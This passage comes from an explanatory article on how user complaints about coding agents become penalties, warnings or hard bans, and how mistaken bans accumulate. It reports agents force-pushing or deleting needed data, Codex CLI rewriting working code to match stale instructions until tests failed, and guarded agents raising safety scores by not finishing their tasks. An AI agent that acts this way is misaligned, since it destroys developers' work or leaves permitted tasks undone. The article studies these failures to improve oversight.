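If an agent would otherwise delete the cache in half its tasks and the limit is one task in ten, λ is 2.2β. If deletion later earns an extra reward of 3β because it speeds up repairs, λ rises to 5.2β and the limit still holds, whereas a fixed penalty would not adjust. In practice, the odds aren't known in advance, so the training software raises λ when deletions exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. As the limit ε approaches zero, λ grows without bound and the penalty becomes a ban.

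Shapira and colleagues apply the same idea to sycophancy. They look for the model that stays closest to the normally trained one without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the original model did before RLHF. Their solution is ordinary RLHF with a penalty for such agreement. They have not tested it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

The method needs a reliable detector for whatever it penalises, and a model trained to earn reward may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The limit also applies only on average. An agent that deletes the cache in one task out of ten could stay within the limit even if that is always the task whose cache nobody can rebuild.

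Software can also warn the agent about a call or ask the developer to confirm it, rather than ban it. Suppose a draft rule matches 100 calls, the developer objects to 10 of them, and a warning stops the agent from making six of the 10 unwanted calls but also nine of the 90 wanted ones. Suppose also that, when asked to confirm each call, the developer approves all the wanted ones and carelessly approves one unwanted one.

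| Response to a match | Unwanted calls that run | Wanted calls lost | Questions to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn the agent | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Require confirmation | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The best choice depends on how much time each outcome wastes. Suppose losing a wanted call wastes five minutes and answering a confirmation question takes one. If an unwanted call takes 20 minutes to put right, confirmation loses 120 minutes in total, a warning 125, doing nothing 200 and a ban 450. If an unwanted call takes only five minutes to put right, doing nothing loses the least time. If it destroys 1,000 minutes of work, the ban loses the least, even though 90 of the 100 calls it blocks were wanted.

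If the penalty grows with the evidence, the software doesn't have to pick a single moment to promote the feedback to a rule. It can have the model generate several possible calls, score each one, and subtract a penalty equal to the probability that the call deserves a ban times the harm it would do. The table uses the previous section's probabilities for independent complaints with no silent exposures. It sets the harm at 5β and assumes that the agent would delete the cache half the time without the penalty.

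| Complaints | Probability that the action deserves a ban | Penalty | Chance that the agent still deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25β | 44% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.7β | 15% |
| 2 | 84% | 4.2β | 1.5% |
| 3 | 98% | 4.9β | 0.7% |

A single accidental click now makes deletion less common but still possible. However, the agent becomes less predictable. After one complaint, a developer who never wants the cache deleted will still lose it in about one task in seven.

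### Which errors suit which option

| Problem with the feedback | Most suitable use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and bad moods | Pooled training, or a penalty that grows with evidence | Later labels outweigh the mistake. |
| Uncertainty about which action the user disliked | Confirmation | If the software picked the wrong action, the developer loses a moment instead of the action. |
| A preference that only one user holds | A rule or confirmation for that user | Pooled training would dilute the preference or impose it on others. |
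| A bias that most users share | Independent judges, plus a penalty on the behaviour they object to | More clicks strengthen the bias. |
| A cost that users accept in moderation, such as slow tests | Constrained optimisation | An average limit matches what they want. |
| Rare and irreversible harm | A ban, or confirmation if the action is sometimes necessary | One-bit labels conceal how serious the harm was. |

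Pooling misattributed complaints is safe only if the blame falls more or less at random. If the software always blames the last action, thousands of complaints about different steps will count against pushing, and training will teach the agent to avoid pushes as surely as a rule would forbid them. Spreading the blame evenly over every action, as Chirra and colleagues do, suits training better, but a tool that wrote rules this way would ban all six actions of the build repair.

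## How a block changes the feedback that follows

Training an agent against an action leaves the action possible, so users can keep rating it. Once a rule stops the agent from deleting the cache, the developer never sees another deletion to approve, and the complaints that led to the ban remain the only evidence. Feedback is therefore less likely to correct a wrong ban than a wrong permission, which keeps drawing complaints until somebody deals with it.

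### How false blocks accumulate

Suppose a company's agents take 200 types of action, and 10 of these deserve a ban. Each month, users see every allowed type 20 times. They complain about 10% of bad actions and 1% of harmless ones. The software bans any type that draws at least two complaints in a month, and it never lifts a ban.

In any month, a bad type has a 61% chance of drawing a ban and a harmless one has a 1.7% chance. The first month brings 6.1 correct bans on average (61% of 10) and 3.2 mistaken ones (1.7% of 190). In the second month, only 3.9 bad types are left to catch, but almost 187 harmless types are still at risk, so about three more mistaken bans follow. The process continues like this:

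| After month | Correct bans | Mistaken bans | Share of bans that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 43% |
| 3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 50% |
| 6 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 65% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 35.1 | 78% |

When bad luck leads to a mistaken ban, the ban prevents the exposures that would probably correct the complaint rate. A harmless type with two complaints in 20 exposures has a complaint rate of 10%, the same rate the software uses for a bad type. Without the ban, another 180 exposures would probably add about two complaints, and the rate would fall to around 2%.

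A stricter threshold slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it. If a ban requires three complaints in a month, 2.3 harmless types are banned after a year and 11 after five years, which is more than the number of correct bans. Bans can also make further bans more likely. If the agent takes as many actions as before but has 45 fewer types to choose from, users see each remaining type about 26 times a month. Under the two-complaint rule, a harmless type's monthly risk of being banned then rises from 1.7% to 2.8%.

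Banks have the same difficulty, because they must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model that gets feedback only on the cases it accepts may never correct its wrongful rejections, even though new feedback keeps arriving.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. In loan terms, every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The bank's model has a single setting, which controls how far it ranks B above A. At zero, the model treats the groups alike and accepts everyone, and a bank that could see every outcome would choose zero. At any higher setting, the bank lends only to group B. Those customers all repay, and retraining on their records pushes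 the setting to its maximum. The model then predicts as confidently as it can that group A is a bad risk, although the bank has not lent to anyone in that group.

### Correcting for ratings that nobody could give

Recommender systems have a milder version of the problem. Users tend to rate films they expected to like, so low ratings are underrepresented in the data. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing not at random." The system itself causes part of the problem, known as exposure bias, because users cannot rate films it never shows them.

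Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting, a method from survey sampling and medical statistics. Each observed rating counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed, or propensity. For N occasions on which an agent could have taken an action, the estimated approval rate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

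Here yᵢ is 1 if the user approved and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the chance of observing that verdict. A verdict that had a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times, to represent similar occasions whose verdicts were not observed.

Suppose a company wants to know how often developers would approve if its agent deleted the cache after every failed build. So far, the agent has deleted it often in small repositories and rarely in large ones, where rebuilding is slow. For simplicity, assume developers rate every deletion.

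| Repositories | Failed builds | Chance of deletion | Deletions | Approved | Weight | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 50% | 300 | 270 | 2 | 540 |
| Large | 400 | 10% | 40 | 16 | 10 | 160 |

The raw approval rate is 286 out of 340, or 84%. The weighted rate is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The weighted figure is right, because developers approve 90% of deletions in small repositories and 40% in large ones, and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

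The correction can change which predictions look more accurate. Schnabel and colleagues tested it on a partly synthetic set of film ratings in which they knew every true rating but revealed only 5%. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.102 stars and another had 0.026. The ordinary average put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look far better. The weighted average recovered both true values.

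Now suppose a rule forbids deletion in large repositories. The chance of observing a verdict there is zero, so the weight, 1/0, is undefined. If the software adds up the verdicts it has, it gets 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. That result would be the same whether developers with large repositories would approve or disapprove of the deletions, and more builds would not change that.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error equals the average value of the actions that never occur, which here is the missing 16 points. They examine three ways to learn from such data:

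- **Restrict the actions.** The system never takes an action that is absent from the data. This is safe, but it rules out the best action whenever that action is among the missing ones.
- **Extrapolate.** A model guesses the missing verdicts from similar cases. The result is only as good as the guesses.
- **Restrict the policies.** The system considers only ways of behaving that seldom use the missing actions. Sachdeva and colleagues found this particularly effective in their experiments.

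Restricting which actions a system can take acts as a hard constraint, so a system that learns cautiously from data collected under a ban will keep the ban, even if it was never justified.

### What simulated feedback loops show

Most recommenders don't ban items, but they show some so rarely that similar problems build up over repeated rounds. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated groups of 100 users whose true preferences were known. When the recommender was trained once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When it was retrained after every round on behaviour it had already influenced, choices became more alike than the users' preferences justified, and users were no better off. Users who gained less from the recommendations generally made choices closer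 to those of their nearest neighbours. If rules pooled from many developers work the same way, developers with unusual needs would lose the most.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied users whose tastes change as they use the system. In their simulation, a click on an item usually moves the user's interest in it a small step up or down, and ignoring the item moves it the other way. They call the loop degenerate if interests drift without limit from where they began. A recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly and always showed the favourites caused faster drift than recommenders that had to learn by experimenting. Random recommendations slowed the drift but did not prevent it. Limiting how often each item appears can prevent it, but the system then needs a steady supply of new items. A developer's tastes may drift too.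 If a block means the agent never pushes code on its own, the developer has no chance to learn to trust it and may become more attached to the ban.

Later simulations gave different results for individual users. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated everyone's purchases on fewer products. The same team revised the finding about individuals in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). They started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly. In some cases, people who followed recommendations more often ended with more varied consumption than people who followed them less, but within each run, individual variety fell steadily.

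This fall occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where users ignore the recommendations completely, so it doesn't show that recommenders narrow people's choices. The simulated users drew 40% of the options they considered from their own most frequent past choices, which may explain much of the narrowing. The evidence on collective concentration is stronger. With one recommender on the Amazon data, a standard measure of inequality between products (0 is equal, 1 is the maximum) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The change on Last.fm was small.

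The change of conclusion also shows that an early check of rules can mislead. In the 200-type example, about two-thirds of a company's bans would be correct after one month, and a company that checked them then might stop checking. By the end of the year, fewer than a quarter of its bans would be correct.

### Blocking a channel or demoting similar videos

YouTube offers both kinds of control. "Don't recommend channel" excludes a source, while "Not interested" asks for less of something without saying exactly what.

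The browser company Mozilla tested these buttons on volunteers' own YouTube accounts between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer a button that either sent YouTube one kind of feedback or did nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, and a model extended their judgements to about 163 million pairs of rejected and recommended videos. Only 27% of the 22,722 participants rejected any videos.

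Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 automated accounts instead. Each account watched 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic, and most then tried one method of removing the topic up to 40 times. The table compares their results with the figures in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*:

| Control | Volunteers: similar recommendations prevented | Automated accounts: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
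|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The studies found roughly similar results for excluding a channel but completely different results for "Not interested". The number of clicks may explain this difference, because dozens of clicks on the same topic show what a user dislikes far more clearly than one click does. The volunteers also kept watching whatever they liked, which may have indicated that they still wanted similar videos. The automated accounts gave no such mixed signals, but each percentage for them averages only 20 accounts with ten homepage recommendations each.

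YouTube objected that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). Mozilla concedes that a single click may not justify suppressing a whole topic. A low score therefore means that the button did not do what Mozilla expected, and some users may have wanted something else.

Excluding a channel removed almost all recommendations from it, but up to 24% of the homepage was still about the same topic, from other channels. Similarly, a ban on "rm -rf .cache" blocks that command but not other commands that delete the same directory. People who had used the buttons nevertheless rated the channel button as more effective than "Not interested", at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.4, perhaps because a channel's disappearance is easier to notice than a gradual decline in a topic.

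Google has tested a way to learn from dislikes without excluding anything. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, added a penalty to the training of a recommender for short videos and similar content. If the model gives a disliked item a probability p of being the next recommendation, the penalty is

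$$-w\,\ln(1-p)$$

The weight w sets how much a dislike counts. The penalty pushes p down, but its gradient stays finite as p approaches zero. Giving disliked items a negative weight in the usual formula, ln p, is more obvious, but its gradient grows without limit as p shrinks, which can destabilise training.

In simulated tests, a dislike cut later recommendations of similar content by 60.8% and of the same creator by 64.1%. When the model received dislikes only as information about the user, with no penalty in training, both reductions were about 23%. On the live homepage, where other parts of the system already responded to dislikes, the overall dislike rate fell by only 2.44%, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%.

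In the product's full-screen feed, the amount of content that a model classified as unsatisfying fell by 0.35%, while the amount it classified as satisfying did not change. This suggests the demotion removed little that users wanted, although the measure could miss losses that affected only a few people. Unlike an excluded channel, a demoted creator can still appear occasionally and win a user back.

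### Why a blocked step is worse than a missing video

A recommender chooses from many similar items. If it wrongly excludes one cooking channel, the user watches another and loses very little. An agent may have no substitute for a blocked step. For example, if a build fails because the cache is corrupt, the agent has to clear the cache, because no edit will fix the build.

When a mistaken ban blocks a necessary step, the developer notices that the repair is unfinished, whereas a viewer doesn't notice a video that never appears. If the agent reports that a rule stopped it, the developer can identify the mistake immediately, so the ban is less likely to last than one on a step that is merely convenient.

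Without that explanation, the failure can lead to another bad rule. Suppose a ban stops the agent from clearing the corrupt cache. The agent edits the build configuration instead, the build still fails, and the developer clicks thumbs-down. If the software attributes the complaint to the agent's last action, it will also ban editing the configuration, even though the complaint was evidence against the first ban. To prevent this, the software should mark every task in which a rule blocked something, and should write no new rule from a complaint about that task until somebody has checked the rule that blocked the agent.

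Testing whether a user still objects to something is also riskier with an agent than with a video recommender. Showing a disliked video again wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but letting an agent delete a database again could destroy the data.

### Getting evidence about a blocked action

The safest experiment is to ask the developer to confirm some blocked calls instead of refusing them all. In the 200-type example, suppose that after a year a reviewer checks one blocked call under each of the 45 bans and judges correctly 95% of the time. If the company lifts a ban whenever the reviewer approves the call, it will lift, on average, about 33 of the 35 mistaken bans and 0.5 of the 10 correct ones.

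The software should choose at random which calls to ask the developer about, and record the probability it used. If the agent asks only when it has no other way to finish, the developer will see unusually well-justified requests, and the ban will look worse than it is. Random selection also makes inverse-propensity weighting usable again. For example, if the agent still proposes deletion after 10% of failed builds in large repositories and the software asks about one in ten of those proposals, the chance of a verdict after such a build is 1% instead of zero.

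Four answers would then represent 400 builds. Each counts 100 times, so one changed answer moves the estimated approval rate by ten percentage points. Such a small sample can still be better than none. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives a condition under which occasionally taking an action reduces the average squared error compared with never taking it:

$$p > \frac{1}{\mu\,(nq+1)}$$

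Here n is the total number of occasions, q is the share of them in the situation of interest, and μ is the action's average reward in that situation. With 1,000 builds, 40% of them in large repositories, and a 40% approval rate, p must exceed about 0.6%. Asking at a rate of 1% is above this threshold, though the company would need many more answers to measure approval accurately.

Since developers may regret what they approved in advance, the software can ask again afterwards if the action is easy to undo.

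Logging takes less effort than a trial run but gives the company less information. When ThumbGate only warns, it logs the matched pattern and the thumbs-down that led to it, and the user can still react to the result, as in a trial run. Its strict mode denies the call, so the user has no result to react to. A log of denied calls can still help if it also records what the agent did next and whether the task succeeded. Chaney and colleagues similarly advise companies to record what their recommenders and users each did, so that analysts can later separate the two influences.

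Replaying tasks in a test environment can supply some of the missing outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a dislike by giving simulated users identical histories, then splitting each history into two branches, one with the dislike and one without. Software could do the same for a rule by replaying a task from the moment of a block, with and without the rule. If the agent repairs the build in two of ten runs with the rule and eight of ten without it, the rule makes the agent much less successful, though the developer may still consider it worth keeping.

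Language models can also simulate users, as in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), where each simulated user has a persona and memory. This would allow thousands of replays, but Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users can misjudge what real ones want. They could help find suspicious rules, but a person would still have to decide whether to lift them.

A company with many rules also needs to decide which to test first. Valdrighi and colleagues offer a useful guide. Their remedy for missing loan outcomes assumes the worst within plausible limits, and in simulated lending it performed almost as well as having every outcome. They prove that its error in one round of retraining is at most proportional to

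$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u-l)\big]$$

where O is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one, and l and u are the lowest and highest plausible chances of a good outcome. Applied to rules, this means multiplying how often a rule blocks by how uncertain its verdict is. Suppose one rule blocks 2% of all calls, and users might approve anywhere from 30% to 90% of them. Another blocks 0.1% of calls, and nobody has any idea how many users would approve. The first scores 0.012 and the second 0.001, so the company should test the frequent rule first, even though it knows less about the rare one.

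## Correcting, overriding and removing rules

Someone who finds that a rule is wrong can override it for one call, rewrite it or delete it. All three are easier if the software has recorded why the rule exists and what it has done since. ThumbGate is a useful example because it covers every step from complaint to block and its documentation changed considerably during 2026.

### How ThumbGate handles a complaint

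To complain, the user types "thumbs down:" and a sentence about what went wrong. In an example from ThumbGate's guide to version 1.18, an agent has force-pushed, overwriting the shared history of a repository. The software saves a negative signal, the user's words ("force-pushed to main, lost commits"), three tags and a domain (version control). If the user gives no details, the software can draft a lesson from up to eight earlier entries and the tool call that failed, according to ThumbGate's *Stop paying for the same AI mistake twice*. It then keeps the complaint open for 60 seconds so the user can add more. A lesson drafted this way is a guess and may attribute the failure to the wrong action.

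Descriptions of the tool give different thresholds for turning complaints into rules:

- *Stop paying for the same AI mistake twice* promises a permanent check after one thumbs-down.
- The guide to version 1.18 says that a check follows two or three occurrences.
- ThumbGate's *Your AI agent is a supply chain attack surface* (2026) describes a warning after one failure and a block after three confirmed failures of the same pattern.
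- Product Hunt's *MCP Memory Gateway*, which describes the tool under an earlier name, gives three identical failures for a rule and five for a block "that cannot be bypassed".

These differences matter because one complaint is much weaker evidence than three independent ones, though three complaints from the same user are not independent.

ThumbGate 1.35 checks calls against rules without using a language model. It compares each call with text patterns and then with the structure of known bad commands, and then looks up rules for the current scope. If nothing matches exactly, it searches for similar rules using embeddings computed on the user's machine. In the documentation's example, "Never delete test directories" becomes the pattern "rm.\*-rf.\*tests", where ".\*" stands for any text. That pattern also matches "rm -rf build && pytest tests/", which deletes the build folder and then runs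 the tests. It misses "rm -fr tests/", which deletes the tests, although the similarity search might catch it.

The effect of a match depends partly on the agent. In Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and ForgeCode, ThumbGate runs in a hook and can stop the call, so a thumbs-down can produce a hard constraint. In Cursor, Cline and OpenCode, the agent requests a verdict from ThumbGate but can ignore it, so the same thumbs-down can produce only a soft signal.

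### The change from blocking to warning

| | Version 1.18 (May 2026) | Version 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a thumbs-down | It "blocks that exact mistake on every future call". | It becomes a lesson, and repeated failures can turn lessons into rules. |
| A call that matches a rule | ThumbGate blocks it. | ThumbGate warns and logs by default, and blocks in strict mode. |
| Life of a rule | Permanent | Rules that the software promoted automatically expire when stale. |

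The default had already changed by July 2026, when ThumbGate 1.28.1 warned about most matches. By default, version 1.35 still blocks leaks of passwords and other secrets, and commands that would stop ThumbGate's own process or turn on its bypass setting. It only warns about destructive deletions and force pushes unless the user turns on strict mode.

Version 1.35 also has a "break-glass" command for cases where a bad rule stops the user from repairing the tool. The user gives a reason, and for up to five minutes ThumbGate allows edits to certain settings files and lets the user clear two checks on proposed code changes. ThumbGate still controls force pushes, broad deletions and package releases. The command helps the user fix a rule without letting the agent do whatever the rule blocked.

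A tool that expires rules nothing has matched recently tends to remove rules against rare disasters and keep the mistaken rules that cause the most trouble. Suppose it retires any rule that goes 90 days without a match. If an agent tries to delete the production database about once a year, any 90-day period has a 78% chance of passing without an attempt, so the tool would probably retire the rule against deletion before it was needed. A mistaken ban on running the tests would match every day and never expire. A fixed review date treats both kinds of rule alike.

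### When to warn, ask or block

The earlier comparison of warnings, confirmation and bans assumed that the user objected to 10 of every 100 matching calls. That share differs between rules, and it changes when someone rewrites a rule or the project changes. Let p be the share of a rule's matches that the user would want stopped. A warning makes the agent drop a fraction w of the unwanted calls and a fraction f of the wanted ones. When the software asks for confirmation, the user carelessly approves a fraction e of the unwanted calls. The average cost per match is then

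$$\begin{aligned}
\text{block:} &\quad (1-p)\,c_{\text{block}}\\
\text{warn:} &\quad p\,(1-w)\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,f\,c_{\text{block}}\\
\text{ask:} &\quad c_{\text{ask}} + p\,e\,c_{\text{miss}}
\end{aligned}$$

Doing nothing costs p × c_miss. With the earlier figures (w = 60%, f = 10%, e = 10%, five minutes for a false block and one minute for a question), the cheapest response depends on p as follows:

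| Harm from one unwanted call | Do nothing | Warn | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | p below 14% | 14–50% | 50–73% | above 73% |
| 20 minutes | below 4% | 4–9% | 9–57% | above 57% |
| 1,000 minutes | below 0.08% | 0.08–0.17% | 0.17–3.8% | above 3.8% |

Warnings work best for mild harms. For a harm that would take up 1,000 minutes of the user's time, a warning is the response that loses the least time only if fewer than about one match in 600 is unwanted. A pattern that matches every "rm -rf" might be that imprecise, because agents often delete temporary folders. A pattern that matches only the production database is more precise, so a user with that kind of rule should turn on strict mode.

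A developer who has approved 50 harmless calls in a row may stop reading the agent's questions. If that raises careless approvals from 10% to 50%, and a harmful call would waste 20 minutes, asking never has the lowest average loss of time. Blocking also wastes less time than asking if a question would hold up an unattended agent for more than five minutes, because even a false block wastes only five minutes in this example.

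### When stricter guards fail to help

These calculations assume that a block prevents harm and that a warning prevents some of it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested both assumptions for guards in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action. On office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks, they compared agents with no guard, agents that could consult the predictor, and agents whose actions the guard could block. Each cell gives the results as no guard → advice → blocking.

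| Model | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 24.2% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 20.0% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 28.9% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 22.0% → 26.0% |

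Blocking improved safety for all four models on the digital tasks, but for only one on the household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens as running without a guard on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones. Advice did little for safety. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted the predictor usually changed their planned action, but the change improved safety at most 20% of the time on the study's measure.

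The predictions became less reliable further into the future. The safety score could also rise without accurate predictions, since an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guard's explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7.

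ThumbGate matches known patterns instead of predicting consequences, so its drawbacks and errors will differ from those in the study. But the study shows why a drop in incidents is not enough to justify a rule, because the agent may only have stopped finishing its work. Anyone reviewing a rule should also check whether tasks succeeded after a block.

### Why old instructions stay

Somebody has to decide to delete a rule, even one that has become useless. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the instruction files of 1,867 software repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its history. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% were removed in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files with a clear record of such a rewrite, the instruction count grew by 2.8% per commit before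 the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

When maintainers removed instructions individually, they were less likely to remove older ones. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added them. Maintainers who know the reason for an instruction can check whether it still applies. Otherwise, they have to test what happens without the instruction. Testing one instruction at a time can mislead, just as replaying a failed run without one action can. If two instructions prevent the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other is in place. The median file has 39 instructions, so testing every combination would take 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, tests.

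In the model, the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, measured in commits, is

$$h(a) \approx \rho(a)\,u(a), \qquad \rho(a) = e^{-ba}$$

where ρ(a) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason, and u(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. The data gave b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every 3.1 commits. If maintainers add A instructions per commit, the expected number after t commits is

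$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| = A\,S_\infty\,t + O(1), \qquad S_\infty = \prod_{a \ge 0}\big(1-h(a)\big)$$

Here S∞ is the share of instructions that maintainers never delete, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded. S∞ stays above zero because the chance of deletion shrinks fast. If it starts at 5.8% and halves every 3.1 commits, about 74% of instructions are never deleted. If the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8%, only 5% would survive 50 commits, and the file would eventually stop growing.

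Chakrabarti estimates S∞ at 74.5%. A file that gains four instructions per commit therefore keeps about three, and has roughly 300 after 100 commits. The estimate covers only individual deletions, so many of these instructions will still disappear if someone rewrites the whole file.

The evidence for forgetting is suggestive but not conclusive. Maintainers deleted older instructions less often than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if instructions mainly became outdated. They also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that the author remembers the reason best. File size explains part of the pattern, because maintainers do not delete proportionally more as a file grows, but the effect of age remained after Chakrabarti controlled for it. Alternatively, maintainers may delete poor instructions early and leave the good ones behind.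 Chakrabarti tested one statistical model of this explanation and it fitted badly, but other versions might fit better.

### What recorded reasons change

Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason, so Chakrabarti ran an experiment to see what would happen if more did. The experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using a word exactly five times. Chakrabarti hid the instructions and asked a language model to work them out from a vague task description and incomplete failure reports. In each round, a fresh model edited the list of instructions, and another model used the list to do the task. In one condition, the editing model could attach a comment to each instruction, visible to later editing models but not to the model doing the task. A typical comment recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at its cause,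 and what had happened since.

After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the benchmark's original instructions, while those with comments were only 1.4% longer. Both kinds of list met 44.0% of the hidden requirements. Recording reasons in comments thus prevented nearly all of the growth without reducing quality, but that quality was mediocre, since the original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements in a related test. The lists were also short. The originals in that test averaged 2.2 instructions, compared with 39 in a typical repository file.

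In a shorter test, editors who wrote comments but could not read earlier ones lost about half of the benefit. Editors who read comments from unrelated tasks cut their lists just as much as those who read their own, but the share of requirements they met was 5.1 percentage points lower. Editors seem more willing to delete when they have any explanation, and the right one also helps them choose what to keep. Replacing the structured comments with free-form text removed almost all of the benefit.

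Chakrabarti also ran a small test on files from real repositories, using reasons that a model had reconstructed from their histories. With these reasons, the editing model deleted 17.1% of the instructions and the remaining file led to 44.2% compliance. Without them, it deleted 6.0% and compliance was 37.6%.

The growth model assumes that the reason for an instruction is available when someone adds it. When a rule comes from a thumbs-down without a comment, the reason exists only in the developer's memory, and colleagues who inherit the rule cannot recover it. If a quarter of a team's rules began with a recorded reason and nobody deleted the others, about 94% of all rules would stay forever.

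Software can guess a missing reason, as ThumbGate does when it drafts a lesson from earlier entries. The test with unrelated comments suggests that a wrong guess can do harm later by giving maintainers the confidence to delete the wrong rule. The record should therefore show whether the reason came from the user, came from the software, or is unknown.

These files only advise the model, so accumulation is more serious for bans, which the agent cannot disregard. Bans are easier to monitor, however, because software can count how often each one blocks an action, while it is hard to tell whether a particular sentence in a file influenced the agent. The count alone does not show whether the blocks were right, because blocking an action prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was harmful.

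### Outdated instructions that agents still follow

Agents skip many instructions, but Xu and Wu (2026) found in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that they usually follow outdated ones. In the study, Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each of 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might say to report messages with "print" although every module had moved to a logging tool.

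The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the current code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file reversed the result. The sentence said to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and the agents did so in 91.4% of choices, with the tests passing in every run. Xu and Wu think that agents favour the file because the model receives it as an instruction, whereas it receives the code as tool output, which models learn to give less authority. However, the file was always the outdated source in this experiment. In a project halfway through a planned change, the old code may be wrong instead, and the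 same sentence would then mislead the agent.

A hard constraint has no such remedy. If a rule blocks the logging tool, telling the agent to prefer the current code changes nothing, because the software will still refuse the call. Somebody has to notice that the rule is outdated, and the agent can help, since Claude Code was very good at reporting conflicts even when it followed the wrong source. A tool could attach these reports to the rule and flag it for its owner to review.

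Many instruction files have no obvious owner. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,387 files in four formats. Averaged across the formats, 18.8% of files listed an owner or contact, and 26.6% included guidance on when to update the file. Of 448 files with recorded changes, 40.4% had changed only once, though a file that rarely changes may still be correct.

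Copies make the problem worse. Some repositories keep a separate file for each coding agent, and Shanto and colleagues found that 16.1% of 386 pairs of matching sections gave different guidance. In one project, the two files named different tools for formatting JavaScript. Enforced rules can also be copied. ThumbGate lets paying users export lessons to other projects, and importing a lesson never changes existing ones, so correcting the original may leave faulty copies elsewhere. Each imported lesson keeps its original ID and the name of its original project, which would help someone find the copies.

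### What a rule record should contain

The problems above point to six things that software should store with every enforced rule. This example continues the build repair, assuming that the developer answered a question about the thumbs-down:

| Field | Example | What it helps someone decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer's thumbs-down on 3 March, with a link to the full run. The developer named the deletion as the cause. | Whether the software blamed the right action, and whom to ask |
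| Reason | "The cache takes an hour to rebuild." These are the developer's words. | Whether the rule still serves a purpose |
| Scope | Deleting ".cache" in this repository, by any command | Whether a match is one the developer had in mind |
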